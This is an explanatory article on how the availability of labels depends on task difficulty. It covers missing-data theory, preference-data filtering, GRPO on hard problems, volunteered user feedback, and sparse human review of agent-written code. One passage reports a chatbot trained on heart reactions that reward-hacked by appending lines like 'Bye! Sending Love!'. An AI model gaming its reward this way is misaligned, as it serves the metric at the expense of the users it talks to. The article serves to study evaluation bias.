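# When the Availability of Labels Depends on Task Difficulty or Category

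## Why it matters which cases get a label

AI developers train and test their systems on labels. A label is a recorded judgement of one case, such as a grade on an answer, a preference between two replies, a reviewer's verdict on a piece of code, a diagnosis, or the result of an automatic test. Labelling takes money and attention, so most projects label only some cases. These are seldom chosen at random. For example, reviewers skip answers they cannot follow, and doctors order tests for patients who already look ill. Statisticians have long studied such gaps as missing data, mostly in surveys and medicine, and most of their vocabulary applies to AI unchanged.

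Suppose a team wants to know how often its AI system answers correctly. Reviewers check some of the answers, and the team reports the share of checked answers that were right. That share equals the accuracy on all answers only if right and wrong answers were equally likely to be checked.

The two figures can differ widely. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed language model whose quality was 34% based on the ratings users chose to give, and 83% after a correction for who gives ratings. The raw figure was too low because unhappy users gave ratings more often. The 83% is an estimate, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

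In other cases, selective labeling makes performance look better than it is. AI developers announce the open mathematical problems their systems solve but rarely list the ones they tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this leaves the public with "a numerator without a denominator". They fixed a list of 68 open problems in advance and ran five AI models on all of them, with a budget of $300 per problem, so that failures were counted as well as successes. The best model scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. Bloom had picked the problems for difficulty, so these scores do not measure how much the announcements exaggerate.

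### Cases, labels and difficulty

For each case, x is everything recorded about it before anyone judges it, such as the topic, the length of the answer and who asked. The label the case would get if somebody checked it properly is y, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The labelling indicator R is 1 if the case has a label and 0 if it doesn't. The labelling probability, which statisticians call the propensity, is the chance that R = 1 for a given case. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) uses this set-up for users' scores of language-model answers, with x covering both the user and the question.

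The team in the example wants E[y], the average of y over all cases. Averaging the labels it has gives E[y | R = 1], the average over labelled cases only. A line of algebra gives the difference:

E[y | R = 1] − E[y] = Cov(R, y) / P(R = 1)

The covariance on the right is positive when correct answers are more likely than incorrect ones to get a label, and negative when they are less likely. The formula doesn't include the number of cases, so a team that collects ten times as many labels with the same reviewing habits will narrow its error bars without reducing the bias.

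When R and y are correlated, difficulty is usually the reason. Difficulty can mean either that a task is hard to do or that its result is hard to check. Some mathematical problems ask for a concrete object, such as a graph with a certain property, which may be very hard to find but easy for a computer to verify. Adamczewski and Bloom describe such problems as having a generator–verifier gap. Most open problems have no such gap because they call for a proof of a general statement. Unless the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it, someone has to read it. Reading takes a lot of expert time. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each.

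Cases that are hard to check are less likely to get a label, and the system is more likely to get a case wrong when the task itself is hard. If these were different cases, leaving the hard-to-check ones unlabeled would distort the average only a little. When they are the same cases, the answers most likely to be wrong are also the least likely to be checked.

Every pipeline also has a default outcome, which is how it treats cases that have no label, whether or not anyone chose it. The team above dropped its unlabelled answers. Other pipelines count unlabelled cases as passes or failures, or fill in a guess.

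### Three kinds of missingness

In *Inference and missing data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused some data to be missing. His paper led to a classification of missing data into three kinds, which the statistician Stef van Buuren illustrates with a weighing scale in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

Labels are *missing completely at random* if every case has the same chance of getting one:

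P(R = 1 | x, y) = c, for some constant c.

Suppose a scale's batteries run out by chance and some weights go unrecorded. The recorded weights are still a random sample of all the weights, so their average differs from the overall average only by sampling noise.

Labels are *missing at random* if the chance of getting one depends on the recorded features and on nothing else about the case:

P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x).

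The name "missing at random" is unfortunate, since the pattern may be systematic. For example, a scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and someone has recorded the surface for every weighing. The plain average of the readings can mislead, for instance if most of the heavy objects were on the soft surface. But on any one surface the failures are unrelated to weight, so an analyst who knows the surfaces can correct the average.

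Labels are *missing not at random* if the chance of getting one still varies with y among cases with identical recorded features. For example, the scale fails more often when weighing heavier objects. Van Buuren's other example is an opinion poll in which people with weaker opinions respond less often. Comparing cases with the same x no longer helps, because the labeled cases still differ from the unlabeled ones in y, the quantity the analyst wants.

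The same reviewing habits can leave labels missing at random or missing not at random, depending on what the team records. Suppose reviewers skip long answers, and long answers are wrong more often. The labels are missing at random if the log includes length and nothing else drives the skipping. Without the length column, they are missing not at random, even though the reviewers behave the same way. The team can't tell the two cases apart from its labelled data, because the difference lies in the values of y that nobody recorded. Different corrections rest on different assumptions about which case applies.

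Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's 1976 paper never uses the term "missing completely at random". Rubin required data to be both missing at random and "observed at random" before an analyst could ignore the missing-data process when reasoning about repeated samples. For Bayesian and likelihood methods, he required missingness at random and that the parameters of the missing-data process be distinct from those under study.

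Rubin's definition also covers only the pattern of gaps that occurred, whereas most later authors, and the formulas above, make a claim about every pattern that could have occurred. Seaman and colleagues describe how two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, disagreed about a study in which measurements could have gone missing for reasons tied to their own values, but none did. Heitjan called the data missing at random, Diggle denied it, and each was right under his own definition. Even when missingness is "ignorable", an analysis that ignores the missing-data process still has to model the data properly, which a simple average of the labelled cases usually does not do. Readers can easily miss this and take "ignorable" as permission to forget about the gaps.

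### When a decision hides the outcome

With the scale, somebody tried to take a measurement and failed. In other settings, a person's decision about the case determines whether anyone will see the outcome. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation *selective labels* and explained it using bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only if the defendant is released can anyone observe whether they return to court. Anyone who wants to test an algorithm against the judge therefore has outcomes only for the people the judge released.

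D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lending version of this problem from his own consulting work. Loan officers approved or refused applications, and the company had repayment records for approved loans. When a machine-learning system would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the company could easily check the system's decision because the borrower had either repaid or defaulted. When the system would have approved a loan that an officer refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The company could therefore measure what it would gain from extra caution, but not what it would gain or lose by lending to more people, even though lending to more people was a large part of the reason for trying the system.

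Training has the same problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that a model fitted to observed outcomes estimates P(y | x, released) and not P(y | x), so its estimates apply to the kind of defendant judges release. For some kinds of defendant, there are no observed outcomes at all. In their example, people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial, so their probability of being labelled can be zero. Such data lack *overlap* (also called positivity), the condition that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. A model can still produce a prediction for a murder suspect, but only by extrapolating from other defendants.

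Whether selective labels are missing at random depends on what the decision-maker saw. D'Amour points out that human decisions may draw on "intangibles" that nobody records. If a loan officer turns down an applicant after an awkward interview, and awkward interviews do predict default, the labels are missing not at random, however much else the loan file records. Refused loans also differ from skipped answers in that they can't be labeled later. A skipped answer is already right or wrong, so a second reviewer can go back and grade it, but a refused loan has no repayment history to check.

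### Missing labels and wrong ones

A team can count the missing labels in a table, but wrong labels look the same as correct ones. The two problems need different remedies, and pipelines regularly turn missing labels into wrong ones.

Missing labels can bias a model when they are filled in with a default outcome. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical datasets that record patients who never had the laboratory test as not having the disease. If y is 1 for patients who have the disease and t is 1 for patients who were tested, and both are 0 otherwise, the recorded label is y × t, assuming the test misses nobody who is ill. Untested patients who are ill are therefore wrongly labeled 0. When doctors test one group less often than another with the same symptoms, the less-tested group looks healthier in the records, and a model trained on those records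 will tend to rate its members as lower risk.

Reviewers may also guess. Suppose a reviewer cannot judge 100 answers, of which 80 are in fact right, and flips a coin for each instead of leaving it blank. The record will show about 50 right answers, and about half of the 100 labels will be false. R equals 1 for every answer, so the team sees complete coverage, and methods designed for missing labels have nothing to correct. A form without a "can't tell" button encourages this kind of guessing.

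Annotators don't always skip hard cases, so how often they skip or guess has to be measured. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI-generated videos follow the laws of physics, sorted videos into four levels of difficulty by how much the annotators' scores disagreed. Annotators skipped few videos, with no clear tendency to skip the hard ones, and spent the longest on the hardest group. A small number of annotators tended to give identical scores when unsure. Measuring disagreement requires at least two scores per video, so this method would miss a video that nearly everyone skipped, but with so few skips this can hardly have affected the results.

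Software makes labelling errors too. Adamczewski and Bloom report that two problems were withdrawn from another benchmark of open problems in July 2026 because its checking programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. A model that had solved one of those problems could have been marked as a failure.

### Labels in training

Labels shape a model's behavior as well as its developers' beliefs about it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fine-tuning language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score r, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the comparisons are commonly modeled with a method that Bradley and Terry published in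 1952, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores mean even odds. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. During this process, the reward model scores many answers that no person has compared, including some of a kind that people always skipped. It extrapolates those scores from the pairs that people did label.

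### A running example

An invented example will help compare the corrections later. An AI system works through 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. It gets 760 of the easy tasks right (95%) and 100 of the hard ones (50%), so its true accuracy is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%.

Reviewers label 90% of the easy tasks, whether the answer is right or wrong. On the hard tasks, they label only 15 of the 100 right answers and 5 of the 100 wrong ones. This may be because a right answer to a hard task sometimes includes a step they can confirm, while a wrong one leaves them unsure whether the mistake is the system's or their own.

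| Tasks | Right, labelled | Wrong, labelled | Right, no label | Wrong, no label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 684 | 36 | 76 | 4 | 800 |
| Hard | 15 | 5 | 85 | 95 | 200 |
| All | 699 | 41 | 161 | 99 | 1,000 |

The team has a record of which tasks are easy and which are hard, so difficulty is part of x. Easy tasks are labelled with probability 0.9, whether the answer is right or wrong. For hard tasks, the probability is 0.15 if the answer is right and 0.05 if it is wrong, so the labels as a whole are missing not at random. Every kind of task has some chance of being labelled, so overlap holds, though only just.

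The missing labels distort the measured accuracy in two ways. Hard tasks are a fifth of the work but get under 3% of the labels. The few hard tasks that did get a label also overstate the system's accuracy on hard tasks, since it got 15 of those 20 right but only half of all hard tasks. Across all tasks, a right answer had an 81% chance of getting a label and a wrong one had a 29% chance. The team doesn't see the figures in the two "no label" columns, so it drops those 260 tasks, divides 699 by 740, and reports an accuracy of 94.5%.

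## How preference and user-feedback data come to lack hard cases

In the running example, labels went missing at a single point, where reviewers left answers to hard tasks blank. In real preference data, a case is usually a prompt with two responses, and the label is a judgement of which response is better. A case can drop out at several points between a user typing the prompt and a reward model training on it, sometimes before any annotator has seen it.

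NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are a useful example of this process because the company published its annotation guide. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes some 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Commercial pipelines may lose cases at other stages. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF, reports that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods behind it.

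| Step | What tends to drop out | What the loss depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | Unsafe requests, very long conversations | Recorded features |
| Routing and flagging | Code outside the coding group, medical and legal advice | Recorded features, if someone keeps the log |
| "Neither response is valid" votes | Prompts on which both models did badly | The judgement |
| Discarding ties | Pairs of similar quality | The judgement |
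| Filtering on agreement | Pairs that divide annotators | The judgement |
| Requiring an answer key | Proofs and open-ended questions | Recorded features |
| Filtering on pass rate | Problems that no attempt solved | The checker's verdicts |
| Waiting for users to react | Whatever users don't bother to rate | Both recorded features and the judgement |

### Losses before anyone judges

Wang and colleagues drew their prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, two public collections of chatbot conversations. They sampled general and scientific prompts by topic and complexity, which should help keep complex prompts in. They also capped the conversation before each response at 2,000 words and filtered out potentially unsafe material. These choices depend on text that anyone can read, so the labels are missing at random. But overlap fails, because a conversation of 3,000 words had no chance of getting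 a label.

ShareGPT holds conversations that users volunteered before April 2023, when models were weak in many languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that people therefore sent simpler prompts in those languages. If so, some hard prompts were missing before the team began its work because users never sent them, and the logs contain no record of them.

The prompts then went to four groups of annotators. The science group needed relevant degrees, the coding group needed work experience in software engineering, and the multilingual group had to be fluent in the language. Any annotator could flag a task, and flagged tasks got no rating. Annotators outside the coding group had to flag a task if the prompt or either response involved non-trivial code. Other flags covered requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, questions about events after July 2024, and tasks that the models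 had no means of doing, such as summarising a web page.

Some prompts don't fit into a single group. For example, labeling responses to a question in Korean about why a Python script crashes requires an annotator who reads both Korean and Python. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset has no code prompts in languages other than English.

Whether a task gets flagged depends mostly on its text, which is a recorded feature as long as someone keeps the flagged tasks. People outside the company often can't see those tasks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the RLHF datasets open to researchers often lack detailed logs of how tasks were routed. Without such logs, an outside analyst can't estimate how likely each task was to be labelled, and may not know that some kinds of task existed.

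### Pairs that annotators could not settle

Annotators who did rate a task chose among six levels of preference, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". Neither this scale nor the list of flags includes "I can't judge this", so an annotator who can't follow a hard answer still has to prefer one response. *HelpSteer2* (2024), on an earlier dataset in the series, describes an instruction to skip samples, but it concerns those with personal information.

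There seem to be no direct measurements of how often annotators of preference data skip tasks at each level of difficulty. The physics-video benchmark described earlier counted skips, but its annotators were scoring videos, and their skip rates may not predict how often people skip a task with 500 lines of code.

There was also a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", which the guide reserves for pairs in which both responses score 2 or lower out of 5 for helpfulness. A single vote for this option removed the sample. Suppose each annotator independently has a 20% chance of voting this way on a hard prompt. The chance of losing the sample is then 49% with three annotators and 67% with five, so adding annotators increases the loss. Because the loss depends directly on the annotators' judgement, these labels are missing not at random. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from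 a well-labelled comparison in which every answer is wrong, so the team could have kept such pairs.

Preference datasets can also lose pairs to ties, even when annotators cannot vote for a tie. HelpSteer3 scored each vote from −3 to 3, with no zero, and kept the three votes that agreed best. It dropped the sample if those three still differed by more than 2 points. Otherwise it averaged them and rounded the result, and it left every pair that rounded to zero out of reward-model training.

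The reward model trained only on pairs for which the three retained annotators all preferred the same response, because the filtering removes the rest. If three votes disagree about which response is better and all are slight preferences, say 1, 1 and −1, the average is 0.33, which rounds to zero, and the sample is removed. If any of them is stronger, the spread is at least 3 points, and the sample is also removed. With five annotators, a 3–2 split can still get through, because the two dissenting votes may be the ones that the team discarded.

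Disagreement of this kind is common. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the better response in about 39% of pairs, even after setting aside those where nobody had more than a slight preference. *HelpSteer2* reports that about half of annotations were excluded, though that covers all the filtering by the vendor and the research team. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among their annotators (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and attribute it partly to the filtering. Their figure describes only the pairs left after filtering, and accuracy measured on those pairs will tend to look better too.

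People also disagree about matters of taste, so contested pairs aren't always hard. Discarding ties may mostly remove easy cases. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Users called 30–40% of these contests a draw. The team had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty of 3,000 questions from 0 to 5, and draws were 1.37 times as likely on those it rated 0. No other level of difficulty made a significant difference. But Arena users judge answers to their own questions. A hired annotator might call a tie because both answers are too difficult for them to judge, and we can't tell from these data how often that happens.

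### Problems without an answer key

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, which removes the need for annotators but limits which problems can be used. In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) started with about 643,000 mathematics problems and ended with 251,122. They required a single closed-form answer, such as a number or a formula. Their filter for proofs matched 40,509 problems, of which 30,357 came from a collection of olympiad problems. They kept 22% of that collection, compared with 54% of a collection of AI-generated grade-school problems, though duplicates, multi-part questions and missing final answers also affected these shares. Whether a problem asks for a proof is recorded, but here too the probability of labelling is zero for problems that do.

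Other projects do train on proofs. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on about 5,000 olympiad-level proof problems, using marking rubrics instead of an answer key. Some of the problems come from the Art of Problem Solving forums, which also supplied part of the Big-Math pool. Proof problems can therefore be used for training if someone supplies a way to grade the proofs.

Albalak and colleagues also wanted to remove problems with wrong answer keys. For most of their sources, they had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each problem 64 times and had the much larger Llama-3.1-405B attempt those in a subset 5 to 8 times each, then dropped any problem for which no attempt matched the key. A problem can fail this test because its key is wrong or because it is too hard, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. They acknowledge that they very likely removed some of the most difficult problems.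 Today's stronger models would solve many of those, so the same filter would remove fewer.

Filters like this don't always remove much data. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of tasks for AI agents that operate a computer, dropped 1,278 tasks that a teacher model either never solved or solved trivially on its first try. This removed under 4% of the tasks, leaving 32,112, and some of the dropped tasks were too easy rather than too hard.

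### When every attempt fails

Even with a checker, a model may learn nothing from a hard problem. One common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes G attempts at the same problem. The checker gives attempt i a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and the attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right ones get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. If all 8 are wrong, every advantage is 0, and the problem adds nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. The same happens when all 8 are right, but then the model has little left to learn from the problem.

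A model that solves a problem with probability p gets all G attempts wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. For p = 1% and 16 attempts, that is 85%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the "dead zone". On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. Problems with no correct attempts drop out of training even though the checker labeled every attempt as wrong. According to *VeriGate* (2026), the only remaining training signal on such problems comes from the penalty for straying from a reference model, which can make the model worse at hard prompts.

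Many developers remove these problems to save computing time. The recipe in *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until every problem in a batch has both right and wrong attempts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a less strict version, in which the developers drop problems with 0% or 100% accuracy after each pass through the data but let some return. Hard problems have a 10% chance of returning, because the model may have since learned to solve them, and easy ones have a 1% chance.

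Other methods try to get a signal from the hard problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the beginning of a solution and lets it finish. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model writes hints after looking at a failed attempt and a reference solution. Both methods require a reference solution, so they can't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

### Feedback that users volunteer

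Nearly all chatbot users ignore the optional feedback buttons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot on "Love Reactions", heart emojis that users can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages got one. The hearts were concentrated in friendly chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one to end a conversation warmly.

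The team labelled a message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. This counted a missing heart as a failure, much as untested patients are counted as healthy in the medical records described earlier. The team raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% of the million training examples, which still left 900,000 zeros. Many of those zeros probably mean only that someone read the message and didn't react.

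The resulting reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the rate at which users gave them. It also penalised some correct refusals, since users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most got 28% more of them, but it had scored lower on helpfulness in offline tests. Too much optimisation also led to reward hacking, and the model repeatedly added lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users tended to leave hearts at goodbyes, so the model had probably learned when users react as well as what they like.

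A lack of feedback also means different things in different conversations. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a correction called ImplicitRM, uses copying as an example. Users may copy a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy a reply from an open-ended conversation, even if they liked it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of factual answers and 80% of conversational replies are good, and that users copy 60% of the good factual answers, 2% of the good conversational replies and no bad ones. Then 62% of uncopied factual answers are good, so not being copied is mild evidence that a factual answer is bad. About 80% of uncopied conversational replies are good, so not being copied is almost no evidence about their quality. A pipeline that counts uncopied responses as failures would record success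 rates of 48% for factual answers and 1.6% for conversational replies, even though both are equally good. The real difference in copying rates is unclear because the ImplicitRM experiments use simulated feedback.

The person rating an answer is usually the person who asked the question, so raters' preferences can be tied to the topics they ask about. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also tend to prefer detailed answers full of jargon. If the log doesn't record expertise, a reward model can't separate what suits the topic from what suits the expert, and a patient who later asks about the same topic may also get an answer full of jargon.

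Attempts to clean up user feedback can remove hard questions as well. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Users have no duty to choose carefully. Cai and Li propose taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other, and using each person's record of choices to estimate how attentive they are. In their model, a user picks the stronger model's response with probability

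1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often that response really is better on the user's questions, and η runs from 0 for coin-flipping to 1 for full attention. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and an inattentive one with η = 0.2 and μ = 1 both pick the stronger model 60% of the time, so their choices alone can't distinguish them.

To get around this, Cai and Li mostly assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. But if someone's questions are so hard that the stronger model seldom does better, that person will look careless, and the filter will discard their labels. When the assumption fails, Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

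### Making everyone answer

Requiring an answer to every question may not solve the problem of skipping and silence, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes and have studied them since the 1960s. One sign of them is that the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

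Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, some annotators had scored the same prompt and response more than once, and one of them gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. When the team removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

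The flips show how much a recorded majority depends on whose answers are counted, but the new majority isn't necessarily right. Random answering could also explain part of the 13-point gap, since someone who answers at random averages about 50, which would lower the score of any prompt that careful annotators put at 90.

The evidence about hard items is indirect. The clearest non-attitudes concerned greetings, which are not difficult. Prompts about values mostly produced what Ghafouri and colleagues call constructed preferences, judgements that people form on the spot, and these carry some signal. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves reward models. They expect preferences to be stable where one response is clearly better, so compulsory labels would probably be least reliable on the pairs that annotators find hardest to choose between.

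## Which code changes go unreviewed

Companies rarely publish a record of what their annotators skipped, but many software projects review their code in public. On GitHub, a website that hosts code, anyone who wants to change a project opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can read and comment on before someone merges it. Coding agents, AI systems that write and submit code with little supervision, now open pull requests too. The project's history shows which changes a reviewer labeled and which passed by default because someone merged them without a review.

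### Agents, people and the projects they work on

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. Among those with a review, AI systems alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed the remaining 31%. People therefore reviewed only 16% of all the pull requests.

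In projects where the dataset has both agent-written and human-written changes, 71% of the agent-written changes had a review, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. People took part about equally often, in 30% of agent-written changes and 31% of human-written ones. However, people took part without AI in 25% of the reviews of human-written code, but in only 8% of the reviews of agent-written code.

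The low overall figure comes mostly from other projects, as subtracting one set of counts from the other shows:

| Projects | Agent-written changes | With a review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With both kinds of change | 9,616 | 6,835 | 71% |
| With agent-written changes only | 23,980 | 6,140 | 26% |
| All | 33,596 | 12,975 | 39% |

Some of the agent-only projects may have a single developer, with nobody else to review changes. The changes also come disproportionately from a few projects. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 33,596 changes and reports that 22 projects supplied half of them and one alone supplied 8,913. Neither paper reports whether that project has both kinds of change. If it doesn't, it accounts for 37% of the changes in the agent-only group, and its review practices could explain much of the low rate there.

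The project a change belongs to is recorded and strongly affects the probability that the change is labelled, so comparisons need to account for it. Duma and colleagues do this only in part, because they pool all the changes from the shared projects. A project with many agent-written changes and few human-written ones therefore still counts for more in the agents' rate than in the humans'. They also don't control for the size or complexity of the changes.

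About 95% of these pull requests date from April to September 2025, and reviewing habits seem to have changed since. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full histories of projects in another public dataset. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that developers merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%.

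### What a missing review means

In the shared projects in Duma and colleagues' data, 69% of human-written changes have no sign of human review, which is hard to reconcile with Agarwal and colleagues' figure of 14%. Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged changes, which explains some of the difference. Much of the rest may come from what each team counts as a review.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied merged changes in 2,135 code repositories belonging to AI developers. They counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review, with or without comments. People reviewed nearly 80% of the changes that had no trace of AI use. But only 20–26% of changes had a human comment on a specific line of code, even after the team excluded accounts that submit changes in bulk. So about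 half of these changes had a formal review but no line comment. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so they would count many of these changes as missing labels.

A developer may also read the code before the pull request exists. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the changes in the dataset that Duma and Siddiq share, and developers typically start Codex from their own tools. Siddiq and colleagues found that half of Codex's changes unrelated to security closed within about a minute of opening. Hardly anyone could review a substantial change in a minute, and the public record doesn't show whether the developer had read it beforehand.

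Agarwal and colleagues found that the person who started the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if the person who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that person counts as the author.

Recorded reviews can also overstate how much code people inspected. Duma and colleagues count comments such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review because their annotators could not reliably separate them from real assessments. In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 2% of comments on human-written changes.

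Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered the question, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this happened more often and 19% said less often. These are self-reports, but they suggest that many labels in a review log are based on a quick look. A method that corrects for missing labels would leave such approvals uncorrected, as it would annotators' guesses.

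Interviewees in the same study said they used to decide how closely to read a change partly based on the author's seniority and past work. These cues became less useful once they couldn't tell how much of the code the author had written or checked. An analyst could record an author's past work and adjust for it, but logs are unlikely to include a reviewer's impression of how carefully the author supervised an agent.

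### Accounts that submit changes in bulk

Bodkin and colleagues found the lowest review rates among 42 accounts that each merged 300 or more changes in at least one quarter of the study. People reviewed about 49% of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. The team defined the group by volume alone, so the figures don't measure how much of this code came from AI.

Part of the fall occurred because the data included newer or less regularly active projects, where these accounts' changes got little review. Among 332 projects active in every quarter studied, the review rate for the same accounts was 44% in June 2026, though it had been as low as 29% in February.

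The gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other changes also depends on how the projects are combined. In June 2026, outside the bulk accounts, people reviewed 71% of changes with traces of AI use and 79% of those without. These figures pool all the changes, so projects with more changes count for more. The team also averaged the projects' review rates, weighting each project by its number of core developers, and got 78% for both groups.

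For example, suppose two projects have ten core developers each. One merges 100 AI-assisted changes and reviews 80% of them, while the other merges 900 and reviews 60%. Pooling the changes gives a review rate of 62%, while weighting each project by its number of developers gives 70%. The pooled rate better reflects how much unreviewed code enters these projects. The weighted rate is more useful for finding out whether reviewers treat AI-assisted code differently in the project where a typical developer works.

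Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only where a tool left a mark, such as a line in the description of a change or a particular branch name. They found such marks on 17% of pull requests in spring 2026. Their "non-AI" group therefore includes an unknown amount of AI-written code, which could hide a real difference between the groups.

Bodkin and colleagues also report that human comments per thousand lines of reviewed changes fell by more than half, from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 by June 2026 for changes without traces of AI and 1.44 for those with them. They treat this as a sign of declining attention and propose that auditors question developers about their own work.

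Much of the decline comes from changes getting larger. The paper's tables imply that the average reviewed change without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. The line counts also include generated files and copied libraries, which few reviewers would read line by line.

### Files that no test can check

Automatic tests can label some code that no person reads. They can't do the same for agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which tell coding agents in ordinary prose how to work on a project. No test can establish whether such an instruction is necessary or up to date, and a bad one can affect everything an agent later does there. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, traced what happened to 2,870 pull requests that changed these files:

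| What reviewers did | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left no usable comment | 721 | 25% |
| Commented only on other parts of the change | 949 | 33% |
| Commented on the instruction file but raised no concern | 408 | 14% |
| Raised at least one concern about the instruction file | 792 | 28% |

About 72% of the changes had no substantive review of the instruction file. The true share is probably higher, because the sample included only pull requests that someone other than the author had commented on. Some of these still had no usable comment, because the commenter could be a bot reporting that it had skipped the review.

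The 949 cases in which reviewers commented only on something else are the most direct evidence that they pass over instruction files. But 69% of the pull requests in the sample also changed other files, typically four, and a reviewer who comments on one or two files out of five will often miss the instruction file by chance. In about a quarter of the 949 cases, the only reviewer was a simple automated tool. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often reviewers pass over an ordinary code file in the same pull requests, so we can't tell how much of the neglect is specific to instruction files.

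AI reviewers commented on the instruction file in 70% of the pull requests that only AI had reviewed, while people commented on it in 47% of those that only people had reviewed. But about 40% of the AI comments summarised the change without judging it. A log that records only whether a comment exists would count these summaries as labels.

### Measuring AI reviewers against human concerns

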